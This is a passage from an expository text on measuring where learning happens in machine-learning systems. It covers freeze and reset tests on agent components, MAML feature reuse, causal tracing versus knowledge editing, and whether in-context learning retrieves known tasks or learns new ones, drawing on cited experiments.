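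The lazy program fits Mitchell's definition of learning, because its performance improves with experience. Storage and lookup can therefore make a learner that handles new cases, as long as it has a suitable way of comparing them. The comparison method is essential but never changes. If the classifier compared fruit by the date someone weighed them, it would fail even with the same stored examples. So a component can be necessary for good performance without having learned anything, and a tester has to measure the effect of *changes* in a component rather than the effect of removing it.

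### The procedure

The tester first lists everything that persists from one task to the next. For an agent, this may include the weights, saved conversations, notes, program files and the index of a search tool. Some agents also have an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones alone. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes research that treats files of written skills as the trainable part of an agent whose weights are frozen, so these belong on the list too. Leaving something out can spoil the test, since an agent with frozen weights and no notes might still improve because it left a useful script in its working folder.

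The tester next runs a freeze test on each component in turn, giving the system the same experience each time. The tester then lets the whole system learn and runs a reset test on each component. Finally, the tester moves each changed component into a fresh copy of the system. If the copy also shows the improvement, the change in that component is enough to produce it.

*From Experience to Strategy* (2025) includes an experiment of this last kind. The researchers built a memory of strategies using GPT-4o and then gave it to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better with the memory than without it. Gemini received none of GPT-4o's weights, so the memory must account for the gain. Conversely, an agent that learns only by saving notes should be only as competent without them as it was at the start, as *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues.

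Each of these tests needs new cases. On old ones, a component could produce the whole improvement by storing the answers.

### Why freezing and resetting can disagree

Freezing a component during training shows whether the rest of the system can learn while that component stays fixed, and resetting it after training shows whether the finished system depends on what the component learned. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) found in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* that the two tests can give quite different results for the same network.

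Researchers trained image classifiers, reset one layer at a time to the random values it had before training, and tested the network without further training. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined performance, while resetting any one of the later layers made little difference. But when they gave a layer different random values, performance fell to the level of guessing, whichever layer it was. The network depended on the particular random values its later layers started with, even though it hardly needed the changes that training made to them. A tester who scrambles or deletes a component instead of restoring its earlier state may therefore credit it with learning that took place elsewhere.

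Resetting one component at a time can also understate what the components have learned. ResNet-152, a much deeper network, misclassified 8.54% of the images in a set of small photographs. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset most of its blocks of layers one at a time, the error rose to only 8.74% on average. Resetting all of those blocks together did far more damage, so they had evidently learned something between them, even though the network could work without what any one of them had learned.

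The researchers also trained the network with all of those blocks frozen at their random starting values. The error was 9.17%, so the remaining layers could learn nearly the whole task when only they were trained, though this was not necessary when the blocks were trained too.

### Dividing the credit between two components

With two components that can change, the tester should try all four combinations. Suppose an agent can save notes and update its weights, and its success rates on new tasks are as follows (the numbers are invented):

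| | Weights frozen | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| **No notes** | 40% | 55% |
| **Notes** | 60% | 62% |

Notes alone add 20 percentage points and weight updates alone add 15, but together they add 22, less than the sum of 35. If we count the notes first, they get credit for 20 points and the weights for 2. If we count the weights first, they get 15 and the notes get 7. Nothing in the experiment favors either order.

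These results could occur if the two components help with many of the same tasks. Out of 100 tasks, the agent might need notes for 7, updated weights for 2, and either one for 13, which adds up to the 22 extra successes. The 13 shared successes can't be attributed to one component more than the other.

A tester could average the two orders, which gives the notes 13.5 points and the weights 8.5. These shares add up to 22, but they depend on the tester's choice of rule for dividing credit, so reporting all four results is more informative. Removing one component at a time from the full system would be especially misleading here. Freezing the notes lowers success by 7 points and freezing the weights lowers it by 2, so neither would seem to matter much, although together they raised success by more than half.

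In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights. The agent worked through 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software library or correcting queries to one database. The researchers scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. The agent learned through its context by keeping records of earlier attempts, and through its weights by updating an adapter with *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded actions more likely.

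The average success rate was 28.8% with neither weight updates nor record keeping, 37.0% with weight updates alone, 49.4% with the best way of keeping records alone, and 51.6% with both. Weight updates alone added 8.2 points and record keeping alone added 20.6, but together they added only 22.8, so much of the benefit overlapped, as in the invented example.

Even with the same model and tasks, the contribution of the weights also depended on which records the agent kept. Weight updates added only 2.2 points when the agent saved just its successes, but 6.3 points when it also saved its failures. With failures saved, the updates helped in all 20 pairs of runs.

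Training the same component can help or hurt, depending on how its weights change. Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained the adapter by *self-distillation*, in which the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see feedback or a successful attempt. Used alone, this lowered the average success rate to 27.1%, slightly below that of the agent that learned nothing. The comparison isn't fully even, because the two procedures used different numbers of attempts and updates.

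In one run on the software library, freezing and resetting ranked the components in opposite orders. When one component was frozen throughout learning, agents succeeded 29.0% of the time if they learned through records and 22.4% if they learned through weight updates. The researchers then took an agent that had learned through both and reset each component in turn. It scored 32.1% with only its updated weights and 23.6% with only its records.

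The two tests measured different things, which may explain the reversal. The second test used tasks the agent had already seen, so the weights may have stored something about particular answers. The records also came from an agent whose weights were changing, and an agent with the original weights may have made less use of them. The reversal was found in only one agent, but it is a good reason to run both tests and to repeat the reset test on new tasks.

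Two components can also add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. *CaliMem* (2026) tested an agent that designs data analyses, adding a persistent memory, a step where the agent predicts each experiment's score before running it, or both. On a task about the effects of protein variants, memory alone added 0.44 points and prediction alone lost 0.09, but the two together added 0.98. The researchers suggest that failed predictions show the agent which of its beliefs to revise, and the memory preserves the revisions. If so, there is no meaningful way to divide the gain between the two components.

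### Meta-learning and the reuse of features

A system can also seem to learn quickly because an earlier process did most of the work. In *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, an outer process trains a system on many related tasks so that it can then learn a new one from very few examples. A well-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), uses two loops. The inner loop starts from weights *θ* and takes a few steps of gradient descent on one task. With a single step, this is

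*θ*′ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*<sub>practice</sub>(*θ*)

Here *L*<sub>practice</sub> is the error on the task's few labelled examples, and *α* is the step size. The outer loop measures the error of *θ*′ on other examples from the same task, sums these errors over many tasks, and adjusts the starting weights *θ* to reduce the total. This makes *θ* a better starting point for the inner loop.

Suppose the system has one weight and each task is to match a target number, either 4 or 6. With squared error and a step size of 0.25, one inner step moves the weight halfway to the target. From a starting weight of 0, one step reaches 2 or 3, which leaves an error of 2 or 3. The outer loop would choose 5 as the starting weight, and one step then reaches 4.5 or 5.5, which leaves an error of 0.5. Most of this improvement came from the outer loop, although it looks like fast learning. If we freeze the weight at 5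 and skip the inner step, the error is still only 1.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) asked whether the same was true of MAML. Their network had to sort photographs into five categories that were not in its training data, given one or five labelled examples of each. It had four layers that extract features from an image, followed by a final layer that assigns a category. The final layer has to change for every task, since its first output might mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. They wanted to know how much the other four layers needed to change.

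The researchers let the outer loop finish, then froze those four layers during the inner loop. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.0% with five examples per category, and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one. Guessing would give 20%. Without freezing, the activations in these layers were nearly identical before and after the inner loop. The layers already computed features that were useful for the new categories.

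They then removed the final layer too. Their program ran the labelled photographs through the frozen layers, stored the resulting activations, and classified each new photograph by its similarity to them. This scored 62.2% with five examples and 48.0% with one, about as well as the full method. The fast phase had become lazy learning, with no change to any weight. The same lookup scored only 43.2% and 32.9% when the layers had random weights, so the outer loop had learned a useful way of comparing photographs.

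This answers the three questions for these networks. The outer loop made most of the change, the change was in the feature-extracting layers, and a comparison with stored examples was enough to generalize to each new task. Someone who watched only the fast phase could easily have overestimated how much the networks learned from the few labelled photographs.

These results come from small image classifiers whose new tasks closely resembled their training tasks. A later method called BOIL does the reverse by freezing the final layer during the inner loop, which forces the earlier layers to change (*FORML*, 2024). *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL does better than MAML when the new tasks come from a different dataset, and that reusing features may not be the best approach there. So the earlier freeze test showed only that the networks did not need to change their features for familiar kinds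 of tasks.

In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) studied what the inner loop changes. In one experiment, each task was to produce sequences that alternate between two tokens, such as "5 42 5 42". Transformers with random starting weights learned almost nothing from five updates, scoring 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. Transformers with starting weights from MAML scored 1.00 after one update on 100 example sequences.

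The researchers then took the weights of a network trained to alternate 1 and 5, added those of one trained on 2 and 6, and subtracted those of one trained on 2 and 5. The resulting network alternated 1 and 6, although nobody had trained it to. Such combinations worked much less reliably for networks that had not been through meta-learning.

The update was essential here because the starting network had no information about which two tokens to use. But the outer loop seems to have prepared a separate adjustment for each token, so the examples only had to supply the tokens themselves. The update therefore did more than reuse fixed features, but much less than learn the alternating pattern from scratch.

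Pretraining raises the same issue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network already trained on another task, as meta-learning with only one earlier task. When a pretrained model learns a skill from a handful of examples, a tester should therefore measure how well the model performs with its weights frozen, and how well an untrained network performs with the same examples.

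### Tracing a fact to a layer

Researchers have also tried to find where a network holds a single fact. The best-known method is *causal tracing*, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works on activations and takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
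2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" and run the model again, so that the probability falls.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, then see how far the probability recovers.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one set of activations raised it to 0.40, that would have recovered (0.40 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 43%, of the lost probability.

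On average, tracing pointed to the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing weights in one of these layers. ROME worked very well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where models store facts.

Hase and colleagues checked this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact and tried to replace it by editing various layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect. They found no such relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, stronger tracing effects even went with slightly worse edits.

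ROME scored above 96% in every layer the researchers tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. The 3.2% came from an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

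They suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact, and that training happens to use some of them. Each layer adds information to what earlier layers passed on, so an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. Tracing follows the information through activations during a run, which is different from finding which weights to change.

Later studies mostly support this caution. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the traced location can depend on the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but if the fact were stored in one place, tracing should point to the same layer for each wording.

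In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Using both tracing and editing, they found the same general region as in ordinary language models. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so they chose where to edit by trying different layers.

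Tracing has been more useful in some other models. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and words with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing the traced layers scored better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures, but three of those gains were under half a point. The last three layers are also a weak baseline. Hase and colleagues compared tracing with a stronger one, which was to choose a good layer and use it for all facts.

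A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a behavior is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the truthfulness of a model with 1,024 *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Earlier researchers had picked out 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. The best edit Wang and Veitch found for those heads made the model about as truthful as retraining the whole model did. But the best edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of those edits were each enough to produce the effect.

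Wang and Veitch searched for whatever edit would produce truthful answers, so their success shows that many places can *control* the output. In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues edited the internal board without aiming for particular moves, so the change in the network's moves is still good evidence that it uses the board, though not that the board exists in only one place.

To check a method for locating knowledge, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is. Comparing the method with another one isn't enough, because the two could agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) chooses which weights will hold certain knowledge before the model learns it, so researchers can test whether a method finds those weights.

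## Examples in the prompt: recognizing a known task or learning a new one

A language model often does better at a task when its prompt includes a few examples, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The weights stay fixed throughout, which amounts to a freeze test. Deleting the examples amounts to a reset test, and it removes the improvement. The change must therefore be in the context and in the activations the network computes from it. But neither test shows how much of the ability the model already had.

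In *task retrieval*, the model uses the examples in the prompt to identify a task it already learned in training. In *task learning*, it uses them to work out a rule it did not learn in training. If a model reads three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and then marks a fourth correctly, it could have done either, since the web has many film reviews with ratings.

### True, random and abstract labels

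A tester can tell whether a model is recognizing a known task or learning a new one by changing the labels on the examples in the prompt. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that language models did almost as well when the labels were random, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". A model could not learn to judge sentiment from random labels, so these models seem to have recognized the task and relied on what they already knew.

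Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared three versions of the same prompts:

| Labels in the examples | A glowing review is marked | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| True | "positive" | Recognizing the task and learning from the pairs |
| Random | "positive" or "negative" by chance | Recognizing the task |
| Abstract | "0" or "1", with a fixed meaning in each prompt | Learning from the pairs |

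In the abstract version, they also removed all instructions. They reassigned the symbols for every prompt because the models already tended to associate "0" with "negative". They ran the test on 16 classification tasks and three model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT), with models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

With random labels, accuracy depended little on model size or the number of examples. Eight examples were enough for the smallest GPT-3 model to beat guessing by about 10 percentage points. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, while large models improved steadily as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with true ones, though the largest LLaMA model did not. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from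 another.

The large models had certainly learned something from the prompt, because they could not have learned in training what "0" meant in it, but they had learned very little. With two labels, the model only has to learn which symbol stands for which class, and that is one bit of information. It can still use everything it learned in training about how people praise and criticize films. Raghu and colleagues' image classifiers likewise had to learn little more than which output went with which category. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might match the new labels to concepts it already has, and that one could call this an advanced form of recognition.

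### Sums that are one too high

A harder test changes the rule itself. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 examples such as 73(?)80=154 and 59(?)22=82, followed by an unfinished one. The hidden rule was *a*(?)*b* = *a* + *b* + 1. Ordinary addition and the new rule always give answers that differ by one, so each reply shows which of them the model used.

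| Examples in the prompt | Answered *a* + *b* | Answered *a* + *b* + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

With no examples, GPT-4 often replied that it did not know what the operation was. After the two examples above, it answered 54(?)97 with 151, the ordinary sum, although both examples contradict ordinary addition. With more examples, it switched to the new rule.

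Lin and Lee explain the switch with a *Bayesian* account, in which the model starts with expectations about which tasks are likely and updates them with each example. In their theory, similar tasks form groups. Examples change both the probability of each group and the model's estimate of the rule within a group, but the group probabilities usually change much faster.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model has learned two groups of tasks. In one group the output is about 1 times the input, and in the other about −1 times. The multiplier varies within each group with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each output has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The prompt follows a new rule with a multiplier of 0.5, and for simplicity every input is 1 and every output exactly 0.5. After *k* examples, the model's estimate for the first group is

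(1 + 0.01*k* × 0.5) / (1 + 0.01*k*)

where 0.01 is the square of 0.1 divided by the square of 1. After four examples, the first group already has a probability of 98%, but its multiplier has moved only from 1 to 0.98. The model has retrieved the nearest familiar task. The multiplier falls to 0.75 after 100 examples and 0.55 after 1,000, as the model gradually learns the new rule.

The theory also explains why a few examples can make a model worse. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. According to Lin and Lee, the first examples can lead a model to retrieve the wrong task. They gave GPT-3.5 an English question with its Korean translation, followed by the question "What is the color of banana?" Instead of translating the second question, the model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow.

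The theory also predicts that random labels should do little harm at first, when the model is only recognizing the task, but that with enough examples the model should start to fit them. Min and colleagues had stopped at 32 examples. When Lin and Lee used more examples, with models that can read longer prompts, the error began to rise.

The addition experiment doesn't settle where the new rule came from. Adding two numbers and then adding 1 is unusual, but people do it whenever they carry a 1 in a long sum. GPT-4 may have needed more examples because it was retrieving a rarer task, not because it was learning a new one. Nobody can rule this out without knowing every task in the training data, so researchers have turned to small networks whose training tasks they choose themselves.

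### A setting where both answers can be computed

A *Markov chain* is a random sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 chains. Each chain had ten states and its own random table of *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of moving from each state to each other state. For every training example, they picked a chain from the set and used it to generate a new sequence of 512 states. The network could memorize the chains, but memorizing sequences would not have helped because it almost never saw the same one twice.

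A network can use two methods to predict the next state. To *identify* the chain, it works out how likely each stored chain is to have produced the sequence, then averages the stored predictions:

*P*(chain *n* | sequence) ∝ *T*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) × *T*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>) × …

*P*(next state is *j*) = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *P*(chain *n* | sequence) × *T*<sub>*n*</sub>(current state, *j*)

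Here *T*<sub>*n*</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that chain *n* moves from state *i* to state *j*. To *estimate* the transitions, the network ignores the stored chains and counts what happened in the sequence itself. If there are *C* states and the current one is *i*,

*P*(next state is *j*) = (1 + times *j* followed *i*) / (*C* + times any state followed *i*)

The extra 1 and *C* keep the estimate from reaching 0 or 1 after only a few observations. Identifying a chain is task retrieval, and estimating its transitions is task learning.

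For example, a network might have stored two chains, each with states A and B. The first stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.2. The prompt is AAABBAAAABB, which has seven stays and three switches. These moves have a probability of 0.9<sup>7</sup> × 0.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.00048 under the first chain and 0.2<sup>7</sup> × 0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0000065 under the second. The first chain is therefore 73 times as likely, and a network that identifies chains will predict another B with a probability of 89%. A network that estimates transitions uses only the states that followed B, which were B twice and A once. It gives another B a probability of (1 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 60%.

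If the sequence came from the first stored chain, the true probability is 90%, so identifying the chain works much better than estimating the probability from the prompt. If it came from a new chain that stays with probability 0.7, a longer prompt will bring the estimate close to 70%, while the identifying network will put more weight on the wrong chain and stay close to 90%. Testing a network on long sequences from new chains can therefore show which method it uses.

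Both methods also have cruder versions that count only how often each state occurs and ignore their order. These versions could not tell these two chains apart, because both chains spend half their time in each state.

### Two thresholds and two circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on the same kind of data and found that the method depends on the number of chains and the length of training. Soon after training begins, all the networks predict from how often each state occurs in the sequence. They then develop differently:

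| Chains in the training set | What the network learns next | After much more training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To identify the stored chain | No change of method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To estimate transitions from the sequence | It changes to identifying the stored chain |
| More than about 7,000 | To estimate transitions from the sequence | It probably keeps estimating |

The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because no one can train a network indefinitely to confirm that it never starts to memorize. The researchers measured how long networks kept estimating before they began to memorize, and this time grew rapidly as the number of chains approached 7,000. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the networks memorized, put the threshold at about 5,000 chains.

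They also traced the parts of the network that carry out each method. To estimate transitions, the network uses an *induction head*, a mechanism that researchers first identified in large language models. In the first layer, each position receives a copy of the state before it. In the second layer, the network finds the positions whose preceding state matches the current one and averages the states at those positions. For AAABBAAAABB, it would average the three states that followed a B, which are B, A and B.

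To identify a stored chain, the network encodes each neighbouring pair of states and averages the codes over the whole sequence into a list of numbers called a *task vector*. Later parts of the network combine this vector with the current state to produce the stored chain's prediction. Gibson and colleagues tested this by replacing one sequence's task vector with another's. The network then predicted according to the second sequence's chain while still reading the first. As with the altered Othello boards, this shows that the network uses the vector.

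The lower threshold depends on whether the network memorizes the chains or forms an induction head first. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while an induction head forms after about the same amount of training however many there are. Whichever develops first makes most of the predictions, leaving little error for the other to learn from. With 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head early or did not form one at all. When the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain each sequence came from, which makes memorizing faster, the threshold rose tenfold.

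The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified network that could use only task vectors, enlarging the part that encodes pairs of states made little difference, but removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions cut the threshold by a factor of ten. The networks were worse at storing and looking up thousands of transition tables than at recognizing which one applied.

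### Why generalization can come first and then disappear

When trained on between 94 and 7,000 chains, networks generalize first and memorize later, the reverse of grokking. In modular addition, a memorized table is no more accurate on the training examples than the general rule, but memorizing Markov chains gives a lasting advantage on the training data because it improves predictions from short sequences. In the example above, a network that identifies the first chain predicts 89% when the true probability is 90%, while the estimating network still predicts 60%. Training never includes a new chain, so losing the ability to handle one doesn't increase the training loss.

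*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) calculates the size of this advantage for a simpler kind of data. Each document has a topic, which gives a probability for each word in a vocabulary, and the document's words are drawn independently with those probabilities. Every word in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the right topic, so the number of words needed to identify a known topic grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics. For example, identifying one of 10,000 topics takes only twice as many words as identifying one of 100.

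Estimating a new topic is much slower because the network has to estimate a probability for every word in the vocabulary. With *V* words in the vocabulary and *t* words in the prompt, the extra error per word is about (*V* − 1)/(2*t*) nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) when the prompt is much longer than the vocabulary. For a 64-word vocabulary and a 640-word prompt, this is about 0.07 bits, and doubling the prompt length halves the error.

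Their theory also predicts which method a network learns first. To identify topics, the network has to learn the probability of each word in every topic. With 512 topics and 32 words, that is about 16,000 numbers, and learning them requires many more words of training data than that. The estimating method almost just converts word counts into probabilities, which a network can learn to do with a table of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. This table doesn't grow with the number of topics, so when there are many topics, the network can learn to estimate long before it has enough data to memorize them.

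Transformers trained on this data followed the predicted curves without any adjustment to the theory. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a flexible enough network must eventually memorize the topics if it has unlimited data and training. This is compatible with the upper threshold of about 7,000 chains, where the networks seem to lack the capacity to do so.

Park and colleagues' results fit this picture of competing methods. A weighted average of the four methods, including the two crude ones, reproduced their networks' predictions almost perfectly. They set the weights using only sequences from the training chains, and the same weights predicted how well each network would do on new chains, including when its performance would get worse. A tester who had only familiar tasks could in principle use the same approach to predict failures on new ones, if the candidate methods are known.

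Larger networks in this study relied more on retrieval. A network with internal representations four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it learned to estimate transitions. The effect of size depends on whether a model can solve the problem using stored tasks, which explains why this result seems to contradict the finding that only large language models learned abstract labels. A wider network can store more of a small, fixed set of chains, but the language models could not have retrieved what "0" meant in a particular prompt, however much they stored.

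### One formula for both

Retrieval and learning are less distinct in the mathematics than in the networks. *A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the best possible predictor for a finite set of chains does both. With few chains, it picks the one most compatible with the prompt, and its error shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer. With very many chains, its predictions approach those made by counting transitions in the prompt.

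Suppose the two-state example had 99 stored chains instead of two, with probabilities of staying of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. After seven stays and three switches, the formula for identifying chains would give another B a probability of about 67%. Counting stays directly gives (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), which is also about 67%. The stored probabilities are so close together that choosing among the chains amounts to estimating the probability of staying. A library of tasks can therefore produce correct answers for tasks it doesn't contain, as an interpolating table can for sums.

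Even so, Gibson and colleagues found two different mechanisms in their networks, and changing one of them had specific effects. But the mechanism alone doesn't show whether a network is recognizing a known task or learning a new one, because in a large enough network trained on enough chains, the circuit that uses task vectors can also handle new chains almost perfectly. Success on new chains is the evidence for task learning, and the circuit explains how the network achieves it.

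Networks can also make the same prediction after inferring different things. Suppose one network puts all its probability on a coin being fair, while another puts half on the coin landing heads 10% of the time and half on 90%. Both will give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) tell such cases apart by having the network continue the sequence many times. The first network's continuations will all be about half heads, while each of the second's will be mostly heads or mostly tails. The researchers used this method on Markov chains and two other kinds of data, and again found both the shift towards general methods with more tasks and the later return to memorizing.

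The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studies training sets with different numbers of extreme tasks. In their theory and experiments, extreme tasks make it easier for a model to settle on the right task when the prompt is unlike most of its training, but make training less reliable when data is limited. Developers therefore have to balance a model's ability to select unusual tasks against its ability to perform them well.

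### Nine tasks and four large models

Nobody can compute the two predictions for a large language model, because nobody can list the tasks in its pretraining text. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) instead used nine tasks with precise rules and as little ordinary language as possible. The tasks included deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros, whether it contains a particular pattern, whether one half of a string is the reverse of the other, and whether a list of moves leads through a maze. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 with up to 100 examples in the prompt, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

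Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and the best averages mostly came with 50 or 100, far more than the handful usually associated with in-context learning. With more examples, the differences between models and between prompt styles shrank. Replacing the instructions with random words made little difference once there were enough examples. The models must therefore have got much of their information about the task from the examples, as one would expect from task learning.

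The results varied greatly by task. Because de Wynter deliberately gave 5% of the cases the wrong label, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%. The best average was 94% for finding a pattern, 80% for counting zeros, 61% for recognizing reversed strings and 16% for working out the balance in a vending machine. On the vending machine task, more examples hardly helped.

Accuracy also fell when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, for instance when the mazes were a different size. The fall was steepest for *chain-of-thought* prompts, which ask the model to write out steps before answering. The slope was −1.4 for these prompts and −0.4 for prompts that contained only examples. If these slopes are percentage points per step between the five test sets, as seems likely, the total losses were only about 6 and 2 points. On average, the loss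 is small compared with the differences between tasks.

De Wynter also reports that simple programs, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees, beat the models' average accuracy on half the tasks. The published table has such baselines for only five of the nine tasks, and they are ahead on three:

| Task | Best average of the models | Best single model | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
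| Even number of zeros | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Finding a pattern | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Reversed strings | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Following stack operations | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Checking a vending machine balance | 81% | 94% | 84% |

The simple programs trained on 2,000 examples, while the models read at most 100. Even so, the best model beat the simple program on every task except counting zeros. A fair comparison would give both the same examples. If the models still did better, they would have used something besides the examples, perhaps knowledge from pretraining or a better way of generalizing.

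The low scores are poor evidence about current systems, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the study excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Working step by step should help a great deal on several of the nine tasks, as it helped GPT-5 find legal moves on unfamiliar chessboards. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but still to struggle with complex tasks and shifted test cases.

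### How much a definition of learning should demand

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The second half of this verdict depends heavily on the definition. The study starts from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the standard version, the examples come from some distribution *P*, which can be anything, and the test cases come from the same distribution. The learner has to find a rule *f* such that

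Pr[error of *f* on new cases from *P* ≤ *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

The learner must be able to do this for any *ε* and *δ* above zero, given enough examples. If *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01, at least 99 out of 100 sets of examples must lead to a rule that gets no more than 5% of new cases wrong. Such a rule is "approximately correct", and the learner only "probably" finds one, because its examples may be unrepresentative.

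In the study's version, the rule must also succeed on cases from any other distribution *Q*. This is a far stricter requirement than the original framework's, though de Wynter describes it as a rewording that leaves the framework unchanged. Suppose a learner finds a rule that is right for 99% of cases from *P*, which meets the standard requirement for *ε* = 0.05. *Q* could contain only the remaining 1%, where the rule is always wrong. To succeed under every *Q*, a rule has to be right on every case, including kinds of cases that never appeared among the examples.

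Very few learners could meet this requirement, so it would rule out most machine learning systems as robust learners, along with the language models. The simple programs in the study also got worse on shifted cases in every task except counting zeros.

Under the standard definition, the losses on shifted cases do not count against learning, though they matter to anyone who plans to use a model on unfamiliar cases. Whether a model has learned a task depends on how accurate it is when the examples and test cases come from the same source. By that measure, the models had very nearly learned to find the pattern but had not learned to calculate the vending machine balance. For most of the other tasks the question remains open, because the definition allows as many examples as the learner needs and the study stopped at 100. Under Mitchell's looser definition, which requires only improvement with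 experience, the models learned almost every task.

None of these definitions separates task learning from task retrieval. A model that already knew how to count zeros and recognized the task from the examples would easily satisfy the PAC requirement. That requirement is about how often the answers are right, so a tester who wants to know where the rule came from still needs to use unfamiliar rules or abstract labels.

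### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Some researchers have proposed that a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt much as it learned in training. As it reads them, they suggest, it carries out gradient descent on a small model that exists only in its activations. Two 2023 papers, one by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues and the other by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, showed that one can construct a transformer that does this exactly.

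The idea is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose the rule is *y* = *wx*, and the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the total squared error, with a step size of 0.2, gives

*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

For a new input of 3, the prediction is therefore 2 × 3 = 6. One can get the same number without ever calculating *w*. Multiply the new input by each example's input, use the results to weight the examples' outputs, and add them up:

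0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6

A simplified attention layer performs this second calculation. It compares the current input with earlier ones and adds up their contents, weighting each by how well it matches. The layer's weights do not change, but its output is the same as a small model's after one step of training. The calculation is also a comparison with stored examples, as in Domingos's formula for trained networks.

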